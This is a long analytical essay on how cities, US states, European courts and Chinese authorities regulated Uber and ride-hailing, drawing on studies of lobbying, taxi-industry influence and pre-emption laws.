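This is suggestive evidence at best. The two revenue measures are closely correlated (0.69), so their effects are hard to separate. Each is associated with more bans when tested alone. Neither measures lobbying, and Paik and colleagues point out that officials may protect large local companies simply because they pay taxes. Existing taxi rules might also explain the pattern. Staley and colleagues found more concentrated ownership in cities with certain restrictive taxi permits, and a city that had long kept out new taxi firms may have been quick to treat Uber as illegal.

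Uber does not appear to have avoided cities with powerful taxi companies, so the sample probably includes the places where those companies had the most influence. One regional manager told the researchers that Uber considered only market size or income when choosing cities, and that by late 2014 it expected hostility everywhere.

The study is observational, so long-serving mayors and large taxi firms were not randomly assigned to cities. The main regressions cover 149 of the 174 cities because figures such as taxi revenue were missing for the rest. Paik and colleagues also recorded only each city's first response, which is the second date in the terms used for regulatory timing. They did not record the settled law or its enforcement.

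### From 36% banned to 77.5% approved

Tzur (2019), in *Uber Über regulation?*, found what looks like the opposite. Of the 40 largest American cities, 31 (77.5%) approved ride-hailing companies. Existing interest groups limited that acceptance somewhat, but regulators seemed to prefer the newcomers to the incumbents and rarely enforced the rules harshly, even when the companies were operating illegally.

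| | Paik and colleagues | Tzur |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 174 that Uber entered, large and small | The 40 largest |
| Dates | Uber's entry in 2011–2015 | First published online in September 2017 |
| What counts | A ban as the first response to UberX | Approval of ride-hailing companies |
| Result | 36% banned | 77.5% approved |

The difference in city size doesn't explain the gap, and adjusting for it would, if anything, make the gap wider. In Paik and colleagues' data, bans were somewhat more common in more populous cities (a correlation of 0.26), so a sample of the largest cities should contain a higher share of first-response bans.

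Differences in the studies' definitions and dates explain more. A city that ordered Uber to stop in Uber's second month there and legalised it in the twentieth would count as a ban in one study and could count as an approval in the other. If the 36% rate also applied to the 40 largest cities, about 14 of them would have started with a ban. Only nine lacked approval in Tzur's count, so at least five would have gone from a ban to approval, and more if some of those nine had never banned ride-hailing.

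Together the studies suggest that taxi companies were much better at getting a hostile first response than at keeping it in force. They don't show how long the typical ban lasted, which would require following the same cities over time.

### Why early bans often failed to last

Uber often kept operating when cities ordered ride-hailing companies out, while Lyft was more likely to comply. Uber had more money and could appeal in court to "buy time", as Paik and colleagues put it, while it gained popularity in the city.

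Ordinary fines did little to stop Uber. If inspectors in a hypothetical city catch one trip in 500 and the fine is $1,000, the expected cost is $2 a trip. A well-funded company could pay that for its drivers and keep growing. To stop the service, the city would need many more inspectors or much larger penalties. Tzur's finding that harsh enforcement was rare suggests that few large cities went that far.

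Uber also changed the politics while it kept operating. Tzur calls such companies "technological regulatory entrepreneurs" because they cover the cost of organising consumers, turn them into campaigners and keep much of the benefit. *Disrupting Democracy* (2016), by Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group critical of Uber, describes this as turning money into political power. In the cases it examined, Uber used campaign tactics and large-scale lobbying against laws and enforcement it opposed. The two accounts differ mainly in whether they treat riders' support as genuine. That support probably was genuine in Washington, where few cabs took credit cards until late 2013, but riders heard about the minimum fare from Uber, which would have been hurt by it.

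Taxi companies had no group of customers to call on as Uber did. Their influence depended on officials who knew them, and those officials' powers came from codes written for taxis and limousines. Once Uber had become popular, a council could keep a ban that inspectors weren't enforcing or write a rule that the company would accept. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018) describe the usual result as separate rules for taxis and their challengers. They argue that Uber first "successfully disregarded" the old rules and then had more influence over the new ones.

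Some bans ended because a higher level of government intervened. Nevada, Colorado and Virginia were among the states that legalised ride-hailing in this period, and their laws overrode conflicting city ordinances.

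## How state laws overrode city rules on ride-hailing

Taxi owners who persuaded a city to restrict Uber could still lose at the state level, because a state can override its cities' rules. In *Uber State Interference*, Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues (2018) counted 41 states that had taken away some or all of their cities' power over ride-hailing companies, most of them within four years. Only the gun lobby had won such limits on cities in more states, with 43. The ride-hailing count includes laws that displace city rules only by implication, so it depends partly on how one reads the statutes.

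The report comes from the National Employment Law Project and the Partnership for Working Families, which campaign for workers' rights and oppose these laws. Its case studies draw on lobbying disclosures and on emails between officials and company lobbyists. The researchers chose the states partly because the companies were active there, so the tactics they describe may be less common elsewhere.

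### From a city rule to a state law

Wen, Walker and Yue (2024), in *By the People and for the People*, counted 130 local bans on ride-hailing in 64 American cities between 2009 and 2019. Fighting the bans one at a time was slow for the companies, and a city that lifted one ban could impose another. A state law could end the dispute in all of that state's cities at once.

Borkholder and colleagues describe how ride-hailing companies got states to override city rules. When a city imposed rules on a company that already had many riders, the company threatened to leave, and sometimes did. It told riders that officials were forcing it out and gave them an easy way to complain. Its lobbyists then asked state legislators for a law that would legalize the service statewide and cancel the city's rules.

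Uber rallied its Florida riders against local and state politicians in early 2016. In January, the Miami-Dade county commission was choosing between two proposals, one that set similar rules for taxis and ride-hailing companies and one closer to what the ride-hailing companies wanted. Uber emailed every rider in the area with the subject line "Save Uber in Miami-Dade" and a link for emailing their commissioner in one click. It also copied the commission's chair, who had backed the similar rules, on every email to another commissioner. He withdrew his proposal. In March, Uber ran advertisements against the president of the state senate, sent mailers to voters in his district and delivered more than 32,000 petition signatures to his office. Florida's cities lost their fight to stop the state from overriding their rules.

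Uber's threats to leave cities were sometimes weaker than they sounded. It called Houston's fingerprint checks for drivers onerous and threatened to leave, but it was still operating there when the state overrode the checks. In Galveston, constituents asked a council member why the city had not "allowed Uber to operate", although Uber had chosen to leave and another ride-hailing company was still working there under the same rules.

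State legislatures also suited ride-hailing companies better than city councils did. Taxi companies and disability groups knew their council members but seldom had the same access to state legislators, who knew less about taxis. A statewide campaign would benefit taxi companies in every city, including those that hadn't contributed, so free-riding was a bigger problem for them than for Uber, which had about 70% of the ride-hailing market. In the states and years that Wen and colleagues studied, ride-hailing companies hired an average of 0.72% of registered lobbyists, while taxi companies hired 0.22%.

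The companies argued publicly that differing city rules raised their costs. The argument has some merit, since a driver in a large metropolitan area may cross several city boundaries in one shift and could need a permit for each. Borkholder and colleagues reply that most businesses deal with different local rules, and that a company able to change its prices every three minutes could do so too. Their reply is more convincing about the companies' software than about drivers' permits. But a state could have set a minimum standard and let cities add to it, as Borkholder and colleagues recommend.

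They also point to a motive that the patchwork argument leaves out. State and federal law mostly decide whether a driver is an employee, so cities have little control over it. Experts estimated that treating drivers as employees would add about 30% to the companies' operating expenses, so a state law classifying drivers as independent contractors was valuable even where cities were friendly to the companies.

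### Austin's vote and the Texas law

UberX and Lyft launched in Austin without permission in the first half of 2014, and the city legalised them that autumn under temporary rules. During the dispute over permanent rules, Uber urged riders to contact Ann Kitchen, who chaired the council's mobility committee, and added a "Kitchen" option to its Austin app that offered a horse and buggy. The council's final ordinance still treated the companies much like taxis and required fingerprint checks.

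Uber and Lyft spent $8.6 million campaigning for a replacement, which went to a public vote on 7 May 2016. Voters kept the council's rules. Borkholder and colleagues calculate that the companies spent $200 for each vote in their favour, which implies roughly 40,000 votes. Both companies stopped service in Austin two days after the vote.

The result suggests that a large number of emails is a poor measure of public opinion. The people who answer an app message are mostly riders who fear losing the service. A citywide vote also includes people who don't use Uber, and riders who like it but still want drivers fingerprinted.

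The companies then lobbied the state legislature, as they had in 2015. Austin's mayor and representatives of Dallas, El Paso, Houston and San Antonio testified against a state bill, HB 100, which passed in May 2017. The table gives Borkholder and colleagues' comparison of the new state law with the rules it overrode in three cities.

| Rule | Austin | Galveston | Houston | Texas law (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
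| Company permit | Yes, fees varied | $120 per vehicle | Yes, 2% of gross revenue | Yes, from the state |
| City permit for each driver | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on surge pricing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Vehicle standards beyond the state inspection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on drivers' hours | 12 in any 24 | No | 12 in any 24 | No |
| Fingerprint checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Lobbying the legislature won the two companies a statewide law and cost less than their failed campaign to persuade Austin's voters. Texas reports lobbying costs only in ranges, which for both companies add up to between $2.7 million and $5.2 million for the 2015 legislative session, 2016 and the first half of 2017.

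Besides the rules in the table, HB 100 contained language on drivers' status as independent contractors, but Borkholder and colleagues could find no public hearing on the 2017 bills in Texas or Florida at which a company or a legislator raised the subject. Public debate was about fingerprints and whether Uber would come back.

Austin's taxis had a year without their two largest rivals, then faced them again under much looser rules than the council had written. It is less clear whether the taxi companies caused this themselves. They favoured fingerprint checks, but Borkholder and colleagues don't trace Austin's rule to taxi lobbying, and the council could easily have wanted the checks for safety reasons.

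### Washington State kept its city rules

In March 2014, Seattle's city council passed a two-year pilot that allowed each ride-hailing company only 150 drivers on the road at a time. Uber, Lyft and Sidecar spent more than $1.5 million collecting over 36,000 signatures to put the ordinance to a referendum. The mayor then opened 45 days of negotiations, after which the city dropped the cap and agreed to release 200 more taxi licences over four years.

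About a year after the pilot ordinance, Washington's legislature passed a narrow bill with support from both parties. It set insurance requirements and exempted ride-hailing drivers from workers' compensation, but the final version left city rules alone. Seattle's council later voted unanimously to let drivers bargain collectively with the companies, after a campaign in which a local Teamsters branch supported the drivers. In 2017 the companies backed a broader bill that would have overridden city rules and made drivers independent contractors. They hired well-connected lobbyists from both sides of politics, but the bill died in the state senate. Washington's cities kept their power to regulate ride-hailing until at least January 2018.

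Unlike in Texas, Seattle compromised before any company left. Washington's legislators therefore had no service to restore, and the companies had already got rid of the rule they opposed most. That can't be the whole explanation, because the bargaining ordinance gave the companies a new reason to want pre-emption and they failed to get it. The drivers also had a union's support. Two states are too few to tell which difference mattered.

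### Estimating what brought state laws sooner

Wen and colleagues used data on all 50 states from 2012 to 2019. They recorded when each state first passed a law allowing ride-hailing, and whether the companies had asked users that year to sign a petition to the state government. In a typical campaign, a message in the app linked to a petition site, which passed the rider's support on to legislators.

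To study timing they used a Cox proportional hazard model, a common kind of hazard model. The hazard, h(t), is roughly the chance that a state still without a law passes one in year t. The model is

h(t) = h₀(t) exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline that all states share and that can change over time, x is a feature of a state in that year, such as a petition campaign, and β measures the feature's effect. A feature multiplies the baseline by exp(β), so β = 0 means no effect. For user mobilisation, β is 1.555, and exp(1.555) is about 4.7. If a state had a 5% chance of legalising ride-hailing in a given year without a campaign, its chance with one would be about 24% under the model.

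Wen and colleagues also counted how many of four user-protection rules each state had adopted once ride-hailing was legal: insurance above the level the industry had agreed with insurers, fingerprint checks, an extra licence for drivers, and yearly third-party vehicle inspections. They chose these rules because taxi companies wanted them and ride-hailing companies opposed them. They used a second model, designed for counts, to estimate how each feature changes the number of rules.

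The table converts their estimates into multipliers and percentages. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals worked out from their standard errors.

| Feature of a state in a given year | Chance of legalisation multiplied by | Number of user-protection rules |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign to mobilise users | 4.7 (2.7 to 8.3) | About 75% more |
| One standard deviation more ride-hailing lobbying | 1.45 (1.28 to 1.64) | About 20% fewer |
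| One more taxi protest | 0.97 (0.76 to 1.25) | No detectable effect |
| Taxi companies' share of lobbyists one percentage point higher | 0.88 (0.71 to 1.08) | No detectable effect |
| One more local ban | 1.36 (0.84 to 2.20) | No detectable effect |

These results suggest that the entrants' politics affected the timing of state laws. They show no clear effect of the incumbents' politics, but the ranges for the taxi industry are wide enough to include effects that would matter. A taxi protest might have cut or raised the chance of legalisation by a quarter. The effect of local bans is just as unclear. Austin's case suggests that city restrictions hurry state laws along, and the estimate points the same way, but the data also fit no effect.

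### Problems with the estimates

Uber chose where to mobilise its users, and it had most reason to do so when a bill was already under discussion. Campaigns would therefore coincide with new laws even if they had no influence on legislators. Wen and colleagues tried to correct for this with an instrumental variable, which is something that helps predict whether Uber ran a campaign but has no other connection with whether the state legalised ride-hailing. They used protest by Airbnb hosts, reasoning that both companies faced similar battles in similar places but lobbied for different bills.

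Airbnb protests predict Uber campaigns, though not very strongly (a coefficient of 1.069 with a standard error of 0.376). The bigger concern is that something else may link Airbnb protests to ride-hailing laws. A state where hosts protest may also have big cities that distrust platforms, or legislators who favor them, and either could affect a ride-hailing law directly. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that laws on the two industries may be related and say they make no causal claims.

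Another problem with their figures for the timing of legalisation is what the model counted. Each time a state legalises, a Cox model compares it with all the states still waiting. If n states are waiting, a model with no useful predictors gives the state that legalised a probability of 1/n. The log likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so each event contributes about −ln n. A fitted model should have a log likelihood at least as high as that of a model with no useful predictors.

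Each state can first legalise ride-hailing only once, so there can be at most 50 events. Even if the model compared each event with all 400 combinations of state and year in the data, the log likelihood could be no worse than about −50 × ln 400, or −300. The reported values, from −1,021.6 to −1,000.9, are well below that limit. The final version of the article, Wen, Walker and Yue (2025), has the same numbers.

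The most likely explanation is that the model counted every year in which ride-hailing was legal as a new event, so a state that legalised in 2015 would count five times by 2019. There were about 220 such state-years, and if the model compared each with around 100 others, the log likelihood would be close to −1,010, which roughly matches the reported value. If so, the 4.7 combines how soon a state acted with how long ride-hailing had been legal there, and can't be read as a multiplier on the chance of passing a first law. For the same reason, the lack of a detectable effect from taxi protests and lobbying would be weak evidence about whether they delayed legalisation.

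Some of the checks that Wen and colleagues ran don't address this problem. Extending the data back to 2009 gave exactly the same estimates, but a Cox model's estimates don't depend on years in which no state legalised ride-hailing. Another type of model gave similar results, but it also used every state-year. Fixing the problem would mean dropping each state from the data once it had passed its first law.

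### Why campaigns went with stricter rules

The estimates for user-protection rules don't depend on the timing model, but they still have the problem that Uber chose where to campaign, and they rest on small numbers. By 2019, 49 states had legalised ride-hailing. Ten required insurance above the industry's standard, five required fingerprint checks, ten required an extra licence and 14 required a third-party inspection. That is 39 rules, or about 0.8 per state, so a 75% increase would raise the average to 1.4. When Wen and colleagues tested the four rules separately, the link with campaigns was only borderline for insurance and fingerprints.

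Uber's campaigns were associated with stricter rules that the company opposed. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because riders agreed with the company on legalisation but not on safety. A campaign reminds legislators that voters are watching, and those voters may want Uber to be legal and its drivers to be fingerprinted. In line with this, the link between campaigns and legalisation was stronger in legislatures where the two parties were closely matched, though this pattern was weaker for stricter rules. Campaigns were also associated with stricter rules where the press had reported more on assaults and crashes involving ride-hailing.

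Riders may also have asked for protection themselves. About 54% of the campaigns let them edit the message to their legislator, and the link with stricter rules was clear only in those campaigns. But Wen and colleagues couldn't read the messages, and the difference between campaigns with editable and fixed messages could be due to chance.

Companies in a weak position could instead have accepted the rules in exchange for legalisation. Wen and colleagues reject this explanation because campaigns were associated with stricter rules even among those that states passed after legalising. This test is fragile because one of the control variables has a coefficient of 15, which would multiply the expected number of rules by almost 4 million. Estimates that large usually result from having too few cases. Compromise therefore remains a possible explanation, and Seattle's deal was a similar trade.

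Uber's petition campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while its lobbying kept growing. Wen and colleagues think the company may have learned that mobilising users could backfire. It may also have needed fewer campaigns as more states legalised ride-hailing.

### Did the newcomer capture the regulators?

Stigler expected established industries to acquire the regulation they wanted. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter argue that Uber did this as a newcomer, which they call "challenger capture". In their account, the main political conflict was between Uber and the taxi industry, and Uber largely won. Customers and drivers had little independent power and depended on "surrogate representation", in which Uber or the taxi industry spoke for them when it suited its own interests.

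If they are right, state laws should resemble what the companies asked for. Some evidence comes from *Informational lobbying, information asymmetry, and the adoption of the ride-hailing model policy* (Wen, 2024). In December 2014 the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, had a model law on ride-hailing. Wen says Uber and Lyft joined ALEC and drafted the model law, while Borkholder and colleagues say both companies renounced their ALEC membership that year but kept other ties. Wen used software to score how close the model law was in meaning to each of 86 laws from 49 states, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.68.

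It is hard to tell how much of the wording that state laws share with the model law was copied, because any two laws on insurance and driver checks for ride-hailing would share a lot of vocabulary, and there is no obvious benchmark for how much. The differences between states are more useful. Laws were closer to the model where ride-hailing companies had more lobbyists, and less close where taxi drivers had protested. Taxi protests may therefore have changed what state laws contained, even if they didn't change when states passed them.

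Taxi companies' lobbyists made little difference to how well ride-hailing lobbyists did. In Wen's estimates, a large increase in ride-hailing lobbyists raised the similarity score by 227% where taxi companies had an average number of lobbyists and by 195% where they had many. Public hearings mattered far more. The same increase raised the score by 294% in states that held no hearing and by 9% in states that did. The score can't exceed 1, so a score of 0.68 couldn't triple. These percentages must therefore start from a much lower base, and only the contrast between them means much. Legislatures may also have held hearings mainly on bills that were already contentious. Still, the contrast fits the idea that ride-hailing companies did best when legislators heard from nobody else.

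Lobbying by insurance companies was also associated with closer copying. Insurers had reason to worry about drivers carrying paying passengers on ordinary car policies, but in March 2015 they agreed on a model for coverage with the ride-hailing companies. Borkholder and colleagues say that the ride-hailing companies then used insurance bills in many states to add provisions on other subjects. The companies had gained the support of insurers, who might have opposed them, while taxi companies found no partner with similar influence.

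The safety rules are a harder test of regulatory capture, because taxi companies wanted them and the entrants did not. Across 49 states and four rules, states adopted 39 of a possible 196, or about a fifth. Only five states required the fingerprint checks that Austin's voters had defended. Collier and colleagues are therefore right that the challenger mostly won, but regulators who served only Uber would not have adopted any of these rules.

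Ride-hailing companies could win these state laws without capturing legislators. Capture means that a regulator serves an industry instead of the public, and most riders wanted ride-hailing to be legal, so legislators who voted for legalisation may have been listening to voters. Leaving out fingerprint checks isn't proof of capture either, since they are slow and private checks may do nearly as well.

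The laws on drivers' employment status are stronger evidence for it. Riders weren't asking legislators to settle the question, and many drivers stood to lose. Borkholder and colleagues found 25 states whose laws presumed or stated outright that drivers were not employees. In 2015 Alaska's labour department told Uber it couldn't operate there without paying for workers' compensation as an employer. Two years later the legislature blocked that decision by passing a law under which the drivers weren't employees.

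Drivers had more success in Seattle, where a union organised them, than in most state capitols. Elsewhere they mostly went to court, usually through lawyers representing groups of drivers. Collier, Dubal and Carter judged in 2018 that those cases had been unsuccessful. The companies kept up their state campaigns after the pre-emption laws passed. A later survey by the Economic Policy Institute, a worker-focused think tank, describes efforts in state after state to override local standards and keep drivers from being classified as employees.

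## Why Uber met different answers in Germany, Sweden, Spain and China

Within one country it is hard to tell whether taxi companies lost because they were weak, because Uber was strong or because they had few legal means to oppose it. Comparing countries helps, since Uber followed much the same plan in each. It usually started with licensed luxury cars, then added a cheap service whose drivers had no commercial licences. Americans know this service as UberX, but in Europe Uber called it UberPop and used the name UberX for cars with licensed drivers. UberPop had disappeared from Germany, Spain and Sweden by mid-2016, while its American equivalent became legal in nearly every state. China had a similar conflict, although its main ride-hailing company was the domestic firm Didi.

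### Which issue, and which allies

Thelen (2018) argues in *Regulating Uber* that Uber caused a different problem in each country. Political economists more often treat a new technology as the same shock everywhere and explain different results by the relative power of the groups it hurts. Taxi companies complained about competition almost everywhere, but national rules determined which issue became the main "flashpoint". That issue determined who else joined the fight, and the resulting alliance shaped the outcome.

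She collected 631 newspaper articles on Uber's regulation (358 American, 184 German and 89 Swedish), published between its launch in each country and June 2016, and hand-coded the issues and participants in each article. The taxi industry appeared in 58% of the German articles, 23% of the American ones and 20% of the Swedish ones. Taxation was a major issue only in Sweden, where 28% of articles mentioned the tax authorities. She used interviews and official documents to trace who had worked with whom.

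In the United States the argument was mostly about consumer choice. Cities and states decided separately, so Uber could play them against one another while rallying its riders. Public transport agencies in Europe tended to be sceptical of Uber, but some American ones, such as those in Atlanta and Dallas, became its partners. The dispute over drivers' employment status went to the courts, where few voters followed it, and taxi companies had few allies as the states legalised ride-hailing from 2013.

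The dispute in Germany was over unfair competition by a company that ignored the law. Uber opened in Berlin with luxury cars in January 2013 and added UberPop in April 2014. Berlin taxi companies sued immediately, and a Hamburg court blocked the service within days of its launch there in July. Taxi Deutschland, a cooperative of taxi companies with its own booking app, then asked a Frankfurt court for a nationwide ban. The court issued a temporary ban around the start of September, and a general ruling in March 2015 made it lasting, less than a year after UberPop arrived.

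Three national associations represented German taxi companies, and the oldest also represented public transport operators. This helped them present taxis as part of a public transport network and win over transport authorities and ministers from both main parties. The head of the federal cartel office suggested that the taxi market might need reform, but few politicians pursued the idea. Taxi companies also ran sting operations against UberPop drivers, who risked enormous fines. With few drivers on the road, riders waited a long time for a car, and Uber never gained the loyal users it could mobilise in American cities.

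Sweden had lifted its limits on taxi numbers and fares in 1990. The big taxi brands owned no cars. They set prices and took bookings for separate firms, which employed most of the drivers. Officials therefore saw Uber as one more brand. The head of marketing at Stockholm's oldest taxi company even welcomed it as "good for the market".

In Sweden, the dispute over Uber was about tax. Taximeters gave the tax agency a record of each driver's earnings, and taxi firms withheld tax from their employees' pay. Uber collected the whole fare through the Netherlands and sent 80% to the driver, so the Swedish agency had no such record. Uber drivers had to carry a taximeter, but they typically set it to the minimum fixed fare of 90 kronor regardless of the trip's length. Taxi companies called this unfair competition. Unions joined them because taxes pay for most Swedish benefits, which people receive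 whether or not they are employees.

After undercover checks, Swedish courts convicted 21 Uber drivers. Uber withdrew UberPop in May 2016 but kept its service with licensed drivers. The government ordered all drivers to have their taximeters read regularly, and a commission recommended letting app-based taxis replace the meter with equipment that reports fares to the authorities. In late 2018 the government was planning a law along those lines.

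Thelen's evidence that the disputes differed is stronger than her evidence for why they did. Newspapers report whatever the parties are fighting over, so German articles may have stressed competition because the taxi companies had chosen to sue over it. The order of events in Germany is more persuasive, because the injunctions came before Uber had many riders. Its lack of popular support therefore can't be explained merely by Germans having tried the service and disliked it.

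### Uber's power as infrastructure

Valdez (2023), in *The politics of Uber*, focuses on the company rather than its opponents. She argues that Uber gains influence as riders, drivers and public agencies come to depend on it, which she calls infrastructural power. Strict early rules keep the service small, which limits its influence over later rules. Threats to leave don't help much, because Uber can sell rides in Madrid only by operating there. It therefore practises "contentious compliance", obeying just enough of the law to stay in the market while fighting to change it.

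The rules that matter most in her account are those for private-hire cars, which passengers book in advance and can't hail on the street.

| City | Private-hire rules, as Valdez describes them | Uber's reach | What regulators did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | No limit on the number of cars | About two-thirds of 100,000 private-hire cars by February 2018 | Dropped a proposed limit in 2015, adopted one in 2018 |
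| Madrid | One licence for every 30 taxi licences | Under 10% of trips | Put the 1-to-30 ratio into national law in 2018 |
| Berlin | Cars had to return to base after each trip | 1,500 of 8,000 taxi drivers working with Uber | Kept the rules, with minor changes |

Thelen dismissed earlier regulation as an explanation because both the United States and Germany regulated taxis heavily. Valdez replies that their rules for private-hire cars differed. New York limited taxis but let private-hire cars multiply, while a private-hire driver in Berlin who dropped a passenger in the suburbs had to drive back empty before taking another booking.

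This explanation fits New York, where Uber never offered rides with unlicensed drivers. It can't explain why so many other American places legalised such rides, which no private-hire licence covered. Thelen's account explains this by divided authority and demand from riders.

The two accounts also differ on Sweden, which Valdez didn't study. By Valdez's reasoning, a market with no limit on cars should have let Uber grow until it could resist new rules. But Thelen points out that Sweden started with looser taxi rules than the United States and ended up with tighter ones. Valdez could reply that Swedish licensing and taximeter rules applied to every car carrying paying passengers, so Sweden was never as open as New York.

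Valdez explains what happened after a defeat better than Thelen does. Uber returned to Germany in 2016 with licensed drivers and taxi bookings, later expanded to cities such as Cologne, and kept lobbying against the return-to-base rule, although Thelen wrote in 2018 that it had more or less given up on the country. Uber followed a similar course in Spain. But New York's 2018 limit fits Valdez's theory poorly, since Uber lost when it was at its largest. She explains that the city turned Uber's importance against it by pointing to the drivers who depended on it for a living. If dependence can either prevent regulation or provoke it, the theory predicts little about a company that has already grown large.

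Spain abolished its limit of one private-hire licence for every 30 taxi licences in 2009, so the limit wasn't in force when Uber arrived in Madrid in 2014. Private-hire licences multiplied until 2015, and a later decree restored the limit. The rule was therefore partly a product of the conflict over Uber, and taxi companies' influence may explain both the rule and Uber's small market share.

### The Barcelona taxi drivers' lawsuit

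On 29 October 2014 Élite Taxi, an association of Barcelona taxi drivers, sued Uber for unfair competition in a local commercial court. UberPop had been running in the city since April. Madrid's taxi association had also sued, and on 9 December a Madrid court ordered the app blocked throughout Spain. Uber left that month. The judge in the Barcelona case asked the EU's highest court whether Uber sold transport or an online service.

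Whether Uber counted as a transport service mattered because the two EU laws that might have protected it did not cover transport. The first protects an "information society service", meaning a paid service supplied at a distance, electronically and on request. If the service is based in another EU country, as Uber's was in the Netherlands, a government can restrict it only for reasons such as public health or consumer protection, and must normally ask the home country to act first. The second limits the licences governments can demand from service businesses in general. The Barcelona judge thought that if either law covered Uber, its conduct couldn't count as unfair.

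The judge referred the question in July 2015, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 20 December 2017 in *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL*. The court accepted that connecting drivers with passengers is in principle a separate service from driving, and would normally count as an online service. But it found that Uber also selected non-professional drivers who would not have carried passengers without the app, and whose passengers would not have found them without it.

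Uber also had "decisive influence" over the terms of each ride. It set at least the maximum fare, collected the money before paying the driver, and could exclude drivers over their conduct or the quality of their cars. The court concluded that the app was part of a larger service whose main component was transport.

The EU had never adopted common rules for urban taxis and similar services, so each member state could set the conditions as long as it respected the general rules of the EU treaty. The court's press release, *The service provided by Uber connecting individuals with non-professional drivers* (2017), added that such rulings bind other national courts facing a similar question. Élite Taxi, a local association, had therefore deprived Uber of a central legal defence throughout the EU, even though it had argued that the EU court had no jurisdiction because the answer depended on facts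 for the Spanish judge to decide.

The ruling allowed countries to ban UberPop but did not require them to. When Thelen wrote, ordinary drivers could still carry Uber passengers in Poland and Estonia. The ruling also concerned only unlicensed drivers, and Uber had already switched to licensed ones in Germany and Spain.

Spanish taxi companies turned next to private-hire licences. In 2018 Barcelona's metropolitan authority required a second, local licence for private-hire cars and limited them to one for every 30 taxis. Private-hire companies challenged the rules in court, and Élite Taxi was among the parties defending them. In *Prestige and Limousine* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that keeping taxis profitable is a purely economic aim, which can't justify restricting a company's freedom to set up in business. Managing traffic or protecting the environment could justify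 a restriction, but the Spanish government told the court that it knew of no study of how private-hire cars affected either one in Barcelona. The court left the final decision to the Catalan judges but made clear that the limit looked unjustified on the evidence before it.

Within weeks the Spanish government declared taxis a "service of public interest" and gave regions new environmental and public-space grounds for limiting private-hire cars, according to Brave New Europe's *Ridehail bosses call for EU action*. Yandle thought lasting rules needed a public-interest argument, and here EU law required one. The German law firm Härting concluded, in *Unequal treatment of car hire companies compared to taxi companies is inadmissible*, that Germany's return-to-base rule is unlawful too if its only purpose is to protect taxi companies' income.

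UberPop lasted about eight months in Spain, but twelve years after it arrived, the terms on which private-hire cars may compete with taxis are still in dispute. In October 2026 Élite Taxi was urging faster progress on a new Catalan taxi law, as reported in Barna News' *Taxi Union Warns Election Could Delay Catalan Law* (2026). By November the Catalan parliament was holding up to five hearings a day on the bill. The private-hire companies' association complained that this left too little time for debate, and the Catalan competition authority had warned that the draft could drive private-hire companies out of the market, according to Barna News' *VTC Firms Denounce Fast-Tracked Taxi Law* (2026). In December, Barna News' *Supreme Court backs limits on driver-hire permits* (2026) reported that Spain's Supreme Court had upheld limits on private-hire permits in parts of Andalusia.

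### Taxi protests in China

Chinese taxi drivers can't vote out a mayor or form an independent union, and they have little chance of overturning a policy in court. *From Taxi to Didi* (Xiong and Qiao, 2025) examines why governments there protected them anyway. It draws on 339 interviews with drivers, company managers, officials and others in 21 cities, and on an analysis of the ride-hailing rules of 252 cities.

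Chinese taxi companies had direct access to officials, because local governments owned some of them outright and relied on the rest for city transport. In Beijing, ten companies owned almost 60% of the taxis. Drivers relied on disruption, such as strikes. Many came from the same county or village and lived near one another, which made it easier to organise a strike without a union. In Shenzhen, over 40% of taxi drivers were once reported to come from a single county in Hunan province. These ties offered another way around Olson's free-rider problem, since a driver who ignored a strike would have to face neighbours he depended on for help.

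The China Labour Bulletin, which tracks labour disputes, recorded 1,204 collective actions connected with taxis and ride-hailing between January 2014 and October 2024. Drivers blocked roads, refused passengers at rush hour and timed protests for sensitive moments. In Qingdao, where the price of a taxi licence had halved between 2013 and mid-2015, drivers struck around the time of an international summit there in 2018. Officials can lose their jobs over unrest on that scale, and one in Shenzhen told researchers that "in China, stability is the top priority".

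Drivers in Nanjing, Chengdu and Shenzhen held large strikes in 2015, and that autumn the transport ministry published draft national rules that would have treated ride-hailing much like taxis. Economists, journalists and middle-class riders attacked the draft, and so did the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful planning agency. On 27 July 2016 the ministry and six others issued a looser version that gave ride-hailing a way to operate legally. It still said these services should be "high-quality" and "differentiated" from taxis, but left local governments to decide what that meant.

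A vice minister explained that the principle would keep the new companies in the expensive part of the market and so soften the impact on taxi drivers. Washington's abandoned minimum fare would have had much the same effect. Of the 252 Chinese cities, 250 set standards for the class of car, and many required one that cost at least 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as a taxi or was correspondingly large. Beijing and Shanghai also admitted only drivers with a local *hukou*, a household registration that is very hard for migrant workers to get. Lanzhou capped the number of cars, but such caps were rare because they risked an investigation by the planning agency.

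Some cities paid the taxi industry instead. In 2016 Taiyuan ordered the replacement of all 8,200 of its petrol taxis with electric cars made by BYD, a company it wanted to invest there. The cars cost 300,000 yuan each, and drivers received subsidies of up to 220,000 yuan. Shenzhen, where BYD has its headquarters, gave drivers about 1,000 yuan a month. It also gave extra licences to taxi companies that bought electric cars and asked them to charge their drivers less in return. Both cities had a car industry that would gain from ride-hailing, so paying the taxi industry to reduce its opposition also served their own plans.

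The interviews make it credible that officials feared strikes, but they don't measure how much the strikes changed the rules. Xiong and Qiao gathered their data mainly between 2018 and 2020, after the ministry had acted, and they didn't test whether cities with more protests adopted stricter limits. Almost every city regulated the class of car, so local protests can't explain why any one of them did, though they may explain how strict its limits were. Other researchers have linked differences between cities' rules to population and traffic congestion, which could also explain some of the rules in Beijing and Shanghai.

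### How much incumbents' strength explains

Taxi companies were well organised in both the United States and Germany, but the results were nearly opposite, so the industry's size or closeness to politicians can't explain the difference alone. German companies had national associations and an unfair competition law that let them sue Uber directly, and a single court could stop the service nationwide. American companies mostly had to persuade officials city by city, and a win in Austin didn't help them in Dallas. Some also went to court, but in Chicago and Milwaukee taxi owners sued the city for legalising ride-hailing.

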